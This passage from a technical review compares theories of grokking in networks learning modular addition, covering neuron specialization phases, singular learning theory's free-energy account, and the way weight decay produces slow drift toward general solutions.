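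### The three phases and Gromov's cosine weights

Rubin and colleagues name three phases. In Gaussian feature learning, every neuron's weights follow a single bell curve around zero. In the first mixture phase, the distribution combines a bell curve around zero with others around the specialized values. In the second mixture phase, neurons from the curve around zero have become exponentially rare, leaving only specialized neurons. Rubin and colleagues interpret the 30% fall in the discrepancy across the first mixture phase as a manifestation of grokking.

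Having trained no networks of their own on modular addition, they compare the specialized weights with those that Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had already written down and found in trained networks. In Gromov's solution, each neuron has one frequency $k$. Its weights for the two inputs and for output $q$ are

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{P}n + \varphi_1\right), \qquad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{P}m + \varphi_2\right), \qquad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{P}q + \varphi_3\right),$$

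with $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$ and phases that are otherwise random.

The neuron adds the first two cosines and squares the result. The square contains a constant, waves in $2n$ and $2m$, a wave in $n-m$, and the wave that matters, which depends on $n+m$. Multiplying by the output weight turns that last one into

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{P}(n+m-q)\right)$$

plus a term with a random phase. The phase rule has removed the phases from this expression, so its contributions from all neurons line up when $q = n+m$ modulo $P$. For any other $q$, the different frequencies cancel. The unwanted waves keep their random phases and nearly cancel as well, more completely in wider networks. Extra neurons repeat the same frequencies with new phases, which improves the cancellation without adding any new features.

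In the networks Gromov trained, the combination $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ clustered around zero, and more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did, because training can adjust individual phases, which the formula sets at random. The same construction works for sums such as $n^2 + m^2$ if the inputs are replaced with their squares.

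Rubin and colleagues' result matches Gromov's solution in the shape of the input weights. Their landscape depends only on the strength of a wave, so the wave's phase is free, as $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are in Gromov's solution. Their calculation averages over the output weights, so it cannot produce the rule for $\varphi_3$.

The number of frequencies per neuron matches less well. Each frequency has its own independent landscape, so a neuron can specialize at several. Taken literally, the theory gives every neuron in the fully specialized phase all 200 distinct frequencies at equal strength, and with random phases their sum would look like noise. In Gromov's solution, each neuron has only one frequency. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that, in a wide enough two-layer network with squared activation, the solution that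 separates right from wrong answers by the largest margin also has exactly one frequency per neuron. Including the missing factor of $4P^2$ would reduce the conflict, because if so few neurons specialized, they would rarely do so at more than one frequency.

The cosine shape depends on the activation function. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds square waves instead of cosines in the input weights of networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In hand-built networks, square waves gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU but lower accuracy with a squaring activation.

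### What the calculation assumes

Rubin and colleagues chose the sixth-order penalty for simplicity. Without some such term, $F(x)$ would keep decreasing at large $x$ and no equilibrium would exist. Their penalty acts on each frequency separately, which keeps the landscapes independent. A more natural penalty would act on the individual weights and couple the frequencies. They say an approximate analysis of that case gave qualitatively similar results.

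That reply supports the existence of a jump, which occurs for every positive $\gamma$ in the simplified version, but not the predicted size of the jump or the noise level at which it happens. Both depend on an added term that ordinary training does not include. The specialized strength is $\sqrt{3/\gamma}$ and the noise at onset is proportional to $\gamma^{-1/4}$, so dividing $\gamma$ by 16 doubles the onset noise. Coupling the frequencies could also affect the shape of the weights, because a penalty on individual weights generally adds an extra penalty when one neuron combines several waves.

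Training on the whole addition table is a larger departure from grokking. As in the cubic theory, it leaves no gap between training and test error. A partial table would also break the symmetries that make all frequencies equivalent and that reduce the discrepancy to one number. Rubin and colleagues respond by citing their simulations on 600 examples, but those networks learned the cubic target. For modular addition, they rely on Gromov's networks, which grok when trained on part of the table. This makes a connection to grokking plausible, but it doesn't show that the transition they calculated still occurs when equations are missing from the table.

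The theory also describes equilibrium, but its own landscape suggests that training would not reach it. At the tie, with the paper's parameters, the barrier adds about 10,000 to the exponent that controls the waiting time. Even at $\sigma^2 = 0.175$ before any learning, when the pull on each neuron is strongest, it adds about 5,000. Neurons that start with small random weights would practically never cross the barrier. Gromov observed grokking with full-batch gradient descent, without added noise or weight decay, so noise-driven hops cannot explain those runs.

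### Neurons measured during training

To see whether neurons specialize separately during a run, researchers need a measurement for each one. The usual choice is the inverse participation ratio, or IPR. If $\tilde w_\nu$ are the wave strengths in a neuron's weights, then

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^4}{\left(\sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^2\right)^2}.$$

It is high when one frequency dominates and falls toward $1/P$ when the strength is spread evenly.

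Gromov tracked the average IPR over all neurons. It rose slowly from the start of training, rose faster from around the time of grokking, kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%, and then levelled off. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar steady rise in a network of 5,000 neurons learning to add four numbers modulo 11. These averages would look the same whether neurons switched one after another or all changed gradually together.

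Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, plotted the IPR of individual neurons. In an ordinary run modulo 97, the histogram shifted to high values after grokking. They also trained networks on half the addition table with 35% of the training labels replaced at random. Without regularization, these networks both learned the addition rule and memorized the false labels, and their histograms had two peaks. When the researchers removed neurons starting from the lowest IPR, accuracy on the false labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. Removing neurons starting from the highest IPR had the opposite effect.

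This is direct evidence that one trained network can contain two kinds of neurons, but the coexistence differs from the one in the theory. The low-IPR neurons in Doshi and colleagues' networks are needed to fit the random labels, which no rule predicts. In the theory, neurons remain unspecialized because the discrepancy is too small to favor specialization. Weight decay and dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) shifted the population toward high IPR. Batch normalization, which rescales neuron outputs, left the low-IPR neurons in place but reduced their outputs, so a histogram of weights alone can overstate how much such neurons matter.

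Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed view over time in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They trained 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, using 80% of the addition table and replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. At epochs 10, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, they recorded each neuron's total weight and how strongly one frequency dominated it. Most neurons shrank toward zero, while the few that grew were each close to a single frequency. Their growth coincided with the rise in accuracy.

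Wang and colleagues explain the split without noise or equilibrium. For small weights, the strengths $u_r$, $v_r$ and $w_r$ of frequency $r$ in a neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights approximately follow

$$\dot u_r = C\,w_r\bar v_r - \lambda u_r, \qquad \dot v_r = C\,w_r\bar u_r - \lambda v_r, \qquad \dot w_r = C\,u_r v_r - \lambda w_r,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $C$ a positive constant and the bar marks a complex conjugate. The growth term is a product of two small numbers, so weight decay wins unless the initial strengths are large enough and their phases suitable. The same competition keeps zero stable in the equilibrium landscape, where $x$ outweighs $gx^2$. Here, though, the random starting weights decide which neurons grow, and none has to cross a barrier. The first frequency to take off in a neuron becomes the dominant one, which also explains why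 neurons end up with one frequency each.

In a smaller test, they followed 50 neurons on the full table modulo 7, recording every 25 epochs. About half developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those the simplified equations predicted the right one from the same starting weights. They don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that, in a network of 512 neurons with squared activation learning addition modulo 23, neurons initialized with a single frequency kept it. This is consistent with frequencies evolving separately, but it doesn't show how a neuron with mixed weights ends up with one.

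Finding two groups of neurons is not enough to establish a mixed phase, because a threshold in the starting weights also produces them. If the feedback argument is right, lowering the noise throughout the mixed phase should increase the number of specialized neurons without changing the strength of each. The IPR cannot test this because it ignores the overall size of the weights. Wang and colleagues tracked size over training time, but did not measure how an equilibrium population changes with noise.

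## The free-energy account from singular learning theory

Rubin and colleagues calculate how probable each setting of a single neuron's weights is. Singular learning theory applies the same kind of calculation to a whole network. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, as in any neural network. The theory divides the parameter space into regions, such as those around a memorizing solution and a general solution, and compares their free energies. A region has a low free energy if its best parameters fit the data closely and many others nearby fit almost as closely.

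### Counting nearly optimal parameters

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how plentiful the nearly optimal parameters are. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, define it through a volume. Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

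$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The whole number $m$ only affects a slowly varying factor.

The exponent $\lambda$ is easy to find when there are only two parameters. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's width by only 10.

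In a model where each of $d$ parameters has its own effect, $\lambda = d/2$. Redundant parameters lower it, so $2\lambda$ is roughly the number of parameters that training has to set precisely. Unlike common measures of flatness, which use the curvature of the loss, the LLC does not change when the model is rewritten in other coordinates. Watanabe also showed that the expected error of Bayesian prediction falls as $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, which is a reason to expect solutions with a low LLC to generalize well. The result concerns solutions that are optimal for the whole task, so it does not apply directly to weights that only memorize.

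### A crossover as data accumulate

The posterior weights each parameter setting by $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $L$ is the average loss per example. Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The total weight of a region is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$. The region's local free energy is then

$$F_n \approx n\,L(w^*) + \lambda \log n .$$

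Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate solution and an LLC 40 lower. Its free energy minus that of the accurate solution is $0.01n - 40\log n$. This difference is about −268 at 10,000 examples, where the simple solution dominates the posterior, and about +540 at 100,000, where the accurate one does. The free energies are equal at $n \approx 42{,}600$. Near that point, about 485 more examples raise the accurate solution's share of the posterior from 10% to 90%, ignoring chance differences between datasets. This is a first-order transition with sample size as the control parameter, because the solutions stay in separate regions while the one with the lower free energy changes.

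In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found a crossover of this kind in a tiny network. The network compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and the important solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons. A pentagon represents only five of the features, with a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLC rises by 1.5 because the sixth feature constrains three more parameters, each of which adds one half. The free-energy formula predicted that the change from pentagon to hexagon would occur at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and found it between 600 and 700.

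### Grokking goes from complex to simple

In these examples, more data favour a more complex solution because it fits better. Grokking instead moves from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one, and both fit the training data almost perfectly. The loss terms then cancel, and the general solution has the lower free energy by the difference in LLC times $\log n$. If the LLCs differ by 40 and there are 1,000 examples, the free energies differ by 276, so the posterior favours the general solution by a factor of $e^{276}$. On these two terms alone, the general solution would also be preferred with ten examples or a million, so there is no threshold.

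A threshold can arise if the memorizing solution becomes more complex as the training set grows. Weights that memorize 1,000 equations will get most new equations wrong, so their average loss would rise if those equations were added to the training set. To fit the larger set, the network needs different weights that store the new equations too.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, measured how much this storage adds to the LLC. They trained some networks on modular addition and others on random commutative operation tables, which a network can only memorize. On addition, the estimated LLC was close to $8p$. On random tables with $p$ up to 25, it was close to the number of training examples, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, which their networks were too small to memorize well.

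If a solution that memorizes $n$ equations has an LLC of $n$ while the general solution's LLC stays at $8p$, the two are equally complex at $n = 8p$. For $p = 53$ that is 424 equations, or 15% of the table. With fewer, memorizing is simpler. This calculation goes beyond what Panickssery and Vaintrob tested, because they varied the number of examples by changing $p$, not the share of the table used for training. It also extends the theory, which derives the $\lambda\log n$ term for a fixed $\lambda$, to a solution whose $\lambda$ grows with $n$. Accounts based on circuit efficiency similarly derive a critical dataset size by comparing the weights each solution needs.

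The smaller terms left out of the formula could also produce a threshold. If the general solution occupies a tiny share of the prior, a constant term raises its free energy. If that constant were 300 and the general solution's LLC were lower by 40, the two effects would balance when $\log n = 7.5$, at about 1,800 examples. Chen and colleagues warn that such constants can matter when $n$ is small.

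The control parameter can also be the temperature, $1/\beta$, instead of the sample size. Cullen and colleagues use an expansion with $n\beta$ in place of $n$, so lowering the noise on a fixed dataset increases the advantage of a low LLC, just as adding examples does in the ordinary formula. This is closer to Rubin and colleagues' main experiment, which varied the noise.

### Closed formulas for quadratic networks

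Cullen and colleagues compare memorizing and general solutions on a fixed training set. They use the theory to rank the solutions and leave the time of the switch to the optimizer. Their network has $d$ inputs, $K$ hidden neurons that square their input, and $p$ outputs. A neuron with input weights $w$ and output weights $v$ adds $v_k(w\cdot x)^2$ to output $k$. It has $d+p$ weights, but doubling $w$ and dividing $v$ by four leaves its contribution unchanged, so only $d+p-1$ directions matter. In the generic case, where the neurons have no further redundancies, each direction adds one half to the LLC:

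$$\lambda = \frac{K(d+p-1)}{2}.$$

The formula holds until the network is wide enough to represent every quadratic function of its inputs. Beyond that width, extra neurons do not increase the learning coefficient. Modular addition has $d = 2p$, so the generic value is $K(3p-1)/2$. Cullen and colleagues use this value for the general solution late in training.

For the memorizing solution, they assume lazy training, so only the output weights count. The LLC then lies between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$. Their standard experiment has $p = 53$ and $K = 1024$, which gives these values:

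| Solution | Weights that count | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | output only | $p(2p-1)/2$ | 2,783 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | output only | $pK/2$ | 27,136 |
| General, generic case | input and output | $K(3p-1)/2$ | 80,896 |

The calculated LLC of the general solution is about three times that of even the most complex memorizing solution, whereas the free-energy account requires the general solution to be simpler. Much of this gap arises because one calculation freezes the input weights and the other lets them vary. A fair comparison would let the same weights vary around both solutions.

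Cullen and colleagues allow for a lower value. They call the generic formula a reference point and note that a trained network may effectively use only $K_{\text{eff}}$ distinct neurons, in which case $K_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $K$. The general solution would fall below the memorizing upper bound only if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons were distinct, and below the lower bound only if at most 35 were. Gromov's cosine solution shows that trained networks have considerable structure, so a reduction is plausible, but the formulas don't establish it.

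The generic formula also assumes that every change in the network's quadratic functions changes its outputs on the data. Modular addition doesn't satisfy this assumption, because each input contains just two ones. Training on 40% of the table, as in the standard experiment, gives about 1,124 equations with 53 outputs each. An exact fit imposes at most about 59,600 conditions on the weights, which limits the LLC of the training loss to about 29,800, well below the generic value.

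Cullen and colleagues test how the LLC scales and report that the final estimate rises linearly with $p$ and with width, even though networks of every width eventually generalize. They conclude that a wider network is more than a small solution with spare neurons attached. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that size had a much weaker effect, with the estimate rising only slightly when they made their network about three times larger. Their value of $8p$ is 424 at $p = 53$, about 190 times smaller than the generic value for Cullen and colleagues' network. The architectures differ, but the gap is so large that it is hard to talk about the complexity of modular addition without specifying the network.

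### The LLC during a grokking run

The measured trajectories support the expected ranking better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained the network with $p = 53$ and $K = 1024$ from 100 random seeds, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001. Their baseline runs lasted 100,000 epochs, with a checkpoint every 100. The estimated LLC rose to a peak while the networks still failed on unseen equations, then fell as validation accuracy rose and training accuracy stayed almost constant. The estimates used only training data, so the fall was not simply another measure of the improving test score.

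The published curve is an average over 100 seeds, so it cannot show whether the LLC drops suddenly in any one run.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss. It peaked before generalization and fell together with the LLC, so the LLC added little information beyond the curvature during the transition. The two measures diverged only after both accuracies had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the curvature rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the loss curve more steeply along the directions that remained.

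Cullen and colleagues then varied the learning rate and measured the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run, counting only networks that reached at least 95% validation accuracy. Higher learning rates gave a smaller gap and a lower peak LLC. This fits the idea that larger steps steer training away from complex solutions, but larger steps also cover more distance per epoch, so a slow drift would end sooner too. They present the link to the LLC as an interpretation rather than a derivation.

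### How the estimates depend on the sampler

Nobody can compute $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for networks of this size. Instead, researchers start a noisy random walk at the trained weights $\hat w$ and measure how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss during the walk} - L(\hat w)\big).$$

The estimate is larger when more directions raise the loss. A spring-like term of strength $\gamma$ keeps the walk near its starting point. When Cullen and colleagues changed only $\gamma$ and the step size of the walk, their estimates for the same trained model varied by "orders of magnitude". They therefore kept the settings fixed, with $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 5$, and relied on comparisons between estimates instead of their absolute values.

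Fixed settings help, but they don't fully solve the problem because the distance a walk covers depends on the coordinates, unlike the exact LLC. If the weights shrink during training, a walk with the same spring and step size explores a different part of the surrounding valley, so the estimate can change even if the LLC doesn't.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests the method on models for which $\lambda$ is known. For a linear network that multiplies two matrices of rank $r$, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the theory gives $\lambda = 100r - 0.5r^2$. The fitted coefficients were 87.3 and 0.43, about 13% and 14% too small, which is good agreement for such an indirect measurement.

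The estimates were less accurate for polynomials of increasing degree, falling below the theoretical value, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval around zero. Lakkapragada attributes this to the fact that different polynomials can coincide on a restricted interval, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. A more likely cause is that high powers of inputs smaller than one in magnitude are almost zero, so their coefficients barely affect the sampler's walk. The estimate then counts only the directions that matter at the sampler's noise level, whereas the definition counts all of them as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

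Estimates made partway through training have another weakness: the method assumes that the walk starts at a minimum. If the loss is still sloping downhill, the walk can find lower values, which distorts the result. Panickssery and Vaintrob reduced this effect by keeping the walk at right angles to the slope, and their estimates then followed the test loss closely. They still describe such measurements as an ad hoc extension with no exact theoretical value. A commenter on *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* could not tell from the curve when generalization began, and suggested that the falling training loss might explain the change.

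### Do free-energy differences predict the delay?

Lakkapragada also tested whether the theory could predict when a network will grok. The prediction is based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, where the waiting time for a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Here the energy is the difference in the network's free energy between when it has only memorized and after it has grokked. If grokking follows the same law, plotting the logarithm of the delay before grokking against this difference should give a straight line.

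The experiment used 500 networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, of which only 168 (33.6%) grokked. The line fitted to these runs had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit explained little of the variation. The sign of the slope is also hard to interpret, because Lakkapragada defines the difference as the earlier free energy minus the later one but says it is negative, which would mean that free energy increases when the network groks. The 332 excluded runs may also include networks that would have grokked with longer training.

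A second test used 60 of the feature-compressing networks that Chen and colleagues had studied. This time the slope was positive, but it became negative under a different rule for detecting transitions. Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

One would expect a weak correlation even if grokking were an escape over a barrier, because the Arrhenius law uses the height of the barrier between two states, not the difference between their depths. The barrier can be low between states of very different depths, or high between states of similar depth. Lakkapragada recognizes this limitation and leaves a method for estimating free-energy barriers to future work.

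Lakkapragada also reports in a footnote that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide network meant to memorize had a lower LLC than a small model built to generalize, because the wide network had so many redundant parameters. A low LLC alone is therefore not enough to identify a general solution. The result doesn't contradict the claim that a low LLC is preferred within one network, since the two models had different architectures.

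### Why the favoured solution may not appear

The amount of data stays constant during a grokking run, so the free-energy ranking of the solutions does too. If the posterior favours the general solution at the end of training, it already favoured it at the first step. The theory can explain why a network might eventually leave the memorizing solution, but not why the change is delayed. Cullen and colleagues accept this point and explicitly decline to equate sample size with training time.

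The ranking also matters only if gradient descent behaves somewhat like a posterior sampler. According to Cullen and colleagues, it does when the steps are small, each batch is a small part of the dataset, and the strength of the gradient noise varies little across parameter space. The last condition is doubtful near an exact fit. With squared loss, an example's gradient is proportional to its remaining error, so the noise nearly vanishes where memorizing and general solutions compete. Gromov's full-batch runs had no such noise at any point in training.

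In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training did not always follow the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the posterior gives the hexagon a higher probability than the pentagon. The researchers trained networks on this many examples for 4,500 or 5,000 epochs, starting either near a four-sided arrangement or from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. They saw several transitions, including one from a four-sided arrangement to a pentagon, but none from a pentagon to a hexagon. They suggest that this change may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. More generally, they write that two solutions can exchange rank in the posterior even if no training run moves from one to the other, because their regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier.

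They propose that the converse is more reliable. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some sample size. Most of the transitions they observed fit this hypothesis, though the analysis was inconclusive for two. The loss fell and the estimated LLC rose in every observed transition.

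Grokking does not fit the hypothesis neatly, because a Bayesian transition driven by more data should raise the LLC, while Cullen and colleagues' estimates fall as the network generalizes. The hypothesis could still hold if the memorizing solution becomes more complex with every added example, or if the smaller terms in the free energy make the general solution less favorable when data are scarce. Even then, it would give the sample size at which the favored solution changes, but the length of the delay would still depend on how the optimizer moves between the two solutions.

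## Weight decay as a slow drift toward smaller weights

Weight decay can move a network out of a memorizing solution gradually, without a jump over a barrier. Once the training error is almost zero, the loss has little effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. If the solution that generalizes has smaller weights than the memorizing one, weight decay may eventually bring the network to it, though weak decay will take a long time. This is the strongest of the continuous accounts because it predicts the length of the delay before generalization.

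### Omnigrok and the weight norm

The familiar version of this idea comes from *Omnigrok*, where Liu and colleagues plotted loss against the weight norm, the length of the vector of all the weights. They held the norm at a chosen value, trained only the direction of the weights, and recorded the training and test loss. On small datasets, the training loss fell as the norm grew and then stayed near zero, forming an L. The test loss formed a U, with its lowest point around a norm $w_c$. Networks with norms well above $w_c$ therefore fit the training data but fail on new data.

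A network that starts at a large norm $w_0$ first moves to a nearby solution that fits. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ (here unrelated to the learning coefficient) then shrinks the norm as $w_0e^{-\lambda t}$, which reaches $w_c$ after

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relation over roughly two orders of magnitude in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. They also found it in networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, starting from weights nine times the usual size. In these networks, the relation held only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay they generalized sooner than predicted, so something else was probably moving the weights too.

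Liu and colleagues then gave the transformer smaller initial weights and kept their norm constant. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, as the account predicts. But smaller initial weights also make training less lazy, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the norm.

The weight norm cannot fully explain grokking. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that many networks are homogeneous: multiplying all the weights by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. A classifier chooses the largest output, so rescaling the weights leaves its choices unchanged. Such a network can therefore implement the same classification rules at any nonzero norm, and a full explanation must also cover why the direction of the weights changes as the norm falls.

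### A path along the zero-loss manifold

A network with many more weights than training constraints can fit its data exactly in infinitely many ways, and these solutions form a continuous set called the zero-loss manifold. Weight decay pulls the weights straight toward zero, which would usually spoil the fit. The loss gradient pushes the weights back when they leave the manifold but doesn't oppose movement along it, so they drift along the manifold toward smaller values.

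*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves this for the noiseless equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w) - \lambda w$$

in the limit of vanishing $\lambda$. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay, which ends on the manifold. To see the slow motion, one has to measure time in units of $1/\lambda$. With $s = \lambda t$, the path approaches the solution of

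$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P_w\,w,$$

where $P_w$ keeps only the part of $w$ that points along the manifold. This is gradient descent on the squared norm, restricted to solutions that fit the data.

The limits of infinite training time and zero weight decay therefore don't commute. If weight decay is removed first, the network stays at the first solution it reaches, however long it trains. Training forever with a small weight decay before taking the decay to zero gives a solution with a smaller norm. The paper identifies grokking with this difference.

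Musat (2025) independently reached a very similar result in *The Geometry of Grokking*. The proof uses the fact that the noiseless equation never raises the penalized loss $L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. A network that starts with an exact fit therefore keeps its training loss below $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w(0)\|^2$ forever, and small enough weight decay keeps it as close to the manifold as one likes. Near the manifold, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, so weight decay drives the motion along it. Because the penalized loss never rises, a network that groks under this equation also cannot have climbed over a barrier in that loss.

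Musat's simplest example is a model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ that learns addition from the single equation 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, it quickly reaches about 0 and 2, which fit the equation but give wrong sums for other numbers. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ to about 1 and 1, the point on that line closest to zero, where the model adds correctly. During this move, the expected squared test error for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution falls smoothly from 2 to nearly 0.

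Musat also trained small two-layer networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction that would lower the norm fastest while preserving the fit. The two matched most closely during grokking. Musat then assumed that the second layer adapts instantly to the first and derived an approximate equation for the first layer alone. Simulating this equation reproduced both the delay and the circular arrangement of the numbers. The agreement supports the theory in a case its proofs don't cover, since both proofs assume smoothness and these networks used ReLU, which is not smooth at zero.

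### A two-weight example

The slow motion can be worked out exactly for a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose product should equal 1. With loss $L = \tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the weights obey

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -(uv-1)v - \lambda u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -(uv-1)u - \lambda v.$$

Multiply the left equation by $2u$ and the right one by $2v$, then subtract. The loss terms are both $-2(uv-1)uv$, so they cancel:

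$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2-v^2) = -2\lambda(u^2-v^2).$$

The imbalance $u^2-v^2$ therefore decays exactly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, regardless of the loss. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and initial weights $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, the model fits from the start, but the imbalance begins at 99.99 and doesn't fall to 1 until $t = \ln(99.99)/0.002$, or about 2,300.

| Time $t$ | $u$ | $v$ | Imbalance $u^2-v^2$ | Weight norm |
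|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 99.99 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.69 | 0.27 | 13.53 | 3.70 |
| 2,303 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.41 |

If $v$ started at 0 instead, the model would first have to fit the data. The product would come within 1% of its target by about $t = 0.05$, but the imbalance would not reach 1 until about $t = 2,300$. The slow stage therefore lasts about 50,000 times as long as the fast one, although both follow from the same equations. During the drift, the product stays within about 0.1% of 1, the weights never jump, and the training loss never exceeds about 0.0000005, so there is no barrier on the path.

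However, every pair with $uv = 1$ computes the same function, so none generalizes better than another. The model shows how a long delay can arise, but it doesn't explain why the test error should fall afterward.

### A provably sharp change

Lyu and colleagues show that the same slow decay can produce a sharp change in what a network has learned. They study smooth homogeneous networks trained with very small weight decay $\lambda$ from very large initial weights, which are a fixed starting point multiplied by a factor $\alpha$. Early on, the norm shrinks in proportion to $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ while the direction of the weights barely changes. While the weights are this large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the network remains lazy, meaning its features stay nearly fixed. When $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ approaches 1, a tiny change is no longer enough, and the features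 have to change.

For classification, the theorem covers any small constant $c$, in the limit where $\alpha$ goes to infinity and $\lambda$ goes to zero as a power of $1/\alpha$. At time $(1-c)\ln(\alpha)/\lambda$, the network still classifies like the lazy solution. By $(1+c)\ln(\alpha)/\lambda$, it has left that regime, and training has begun to increase the margin, the amount by which the network gets its least certain training example right. If the lazy solution generalizes badly and the large-margin solution generalizes well, the test error falls between those times.

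The change is sharp relative to the delay before it, but it can still be slow. The factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ takes $2.3/\lambda$ to fall from 10 to 1 for any $\alpha$. That is half of the total delay of $4.6/\lambda$ when $\alpha = 100$, and a sixth of the total delay of $13.8/\lambda$ when $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$. A curve can therefore sharpen as a parameter goes to infinity without two competing states, so this sharpening is weaker evidence for a first-order transition than it may seem.

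They illustrate the effect with a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, trained by full-batch gradient descent on 40% of the table. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance and reached 100% only after roughly ten times as many. The learning rate was 0.002 and the weight decay 0.0001, so a time of $1/\lambda$ is 5 million steps, which is comparable to the delay. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the rise in test accuracy further.

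### The weight-decay clock

Practical optimizers use momentum, so each step includes a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, works out how momentum affects the delay. The exact results cover models whose output is linear in their weights, trained on squared error with the full training set at every step.

Such a model has directions in weight space that change its training predictions, and training settles these quickly. Other directions change no prediction at all, on any input. What matters for grokking is the remaining set, directions that leave every training prediction unchanged but alter predictions on new inputs. Moving along them doesn't affect the training loss, a symmetry that weight decay breaks only weakly. With learning rate $\eta$, the distance still to go along such a direction shrinks by a fraction of about $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$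 per step. Shrinking it from $q_0$ to a small threshold $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{q_0}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Without momentum, this is the formula from *Omnigrok* again, with steps in place of time.

Kim tested the scaling on addition modulo 17, training on 158 of the 289 equations. The network had 128 hidden neurons with squared activation, and its initial weights were five times the standard size. In one run, training accuracy reached 100% at about step 400 and test accuracy reached 90% at about step 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, which varied $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ by a factor of 60. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in the allotted time, the number of steps needed grew nearly in proportion to that ratio, with an exponent of 1.01.

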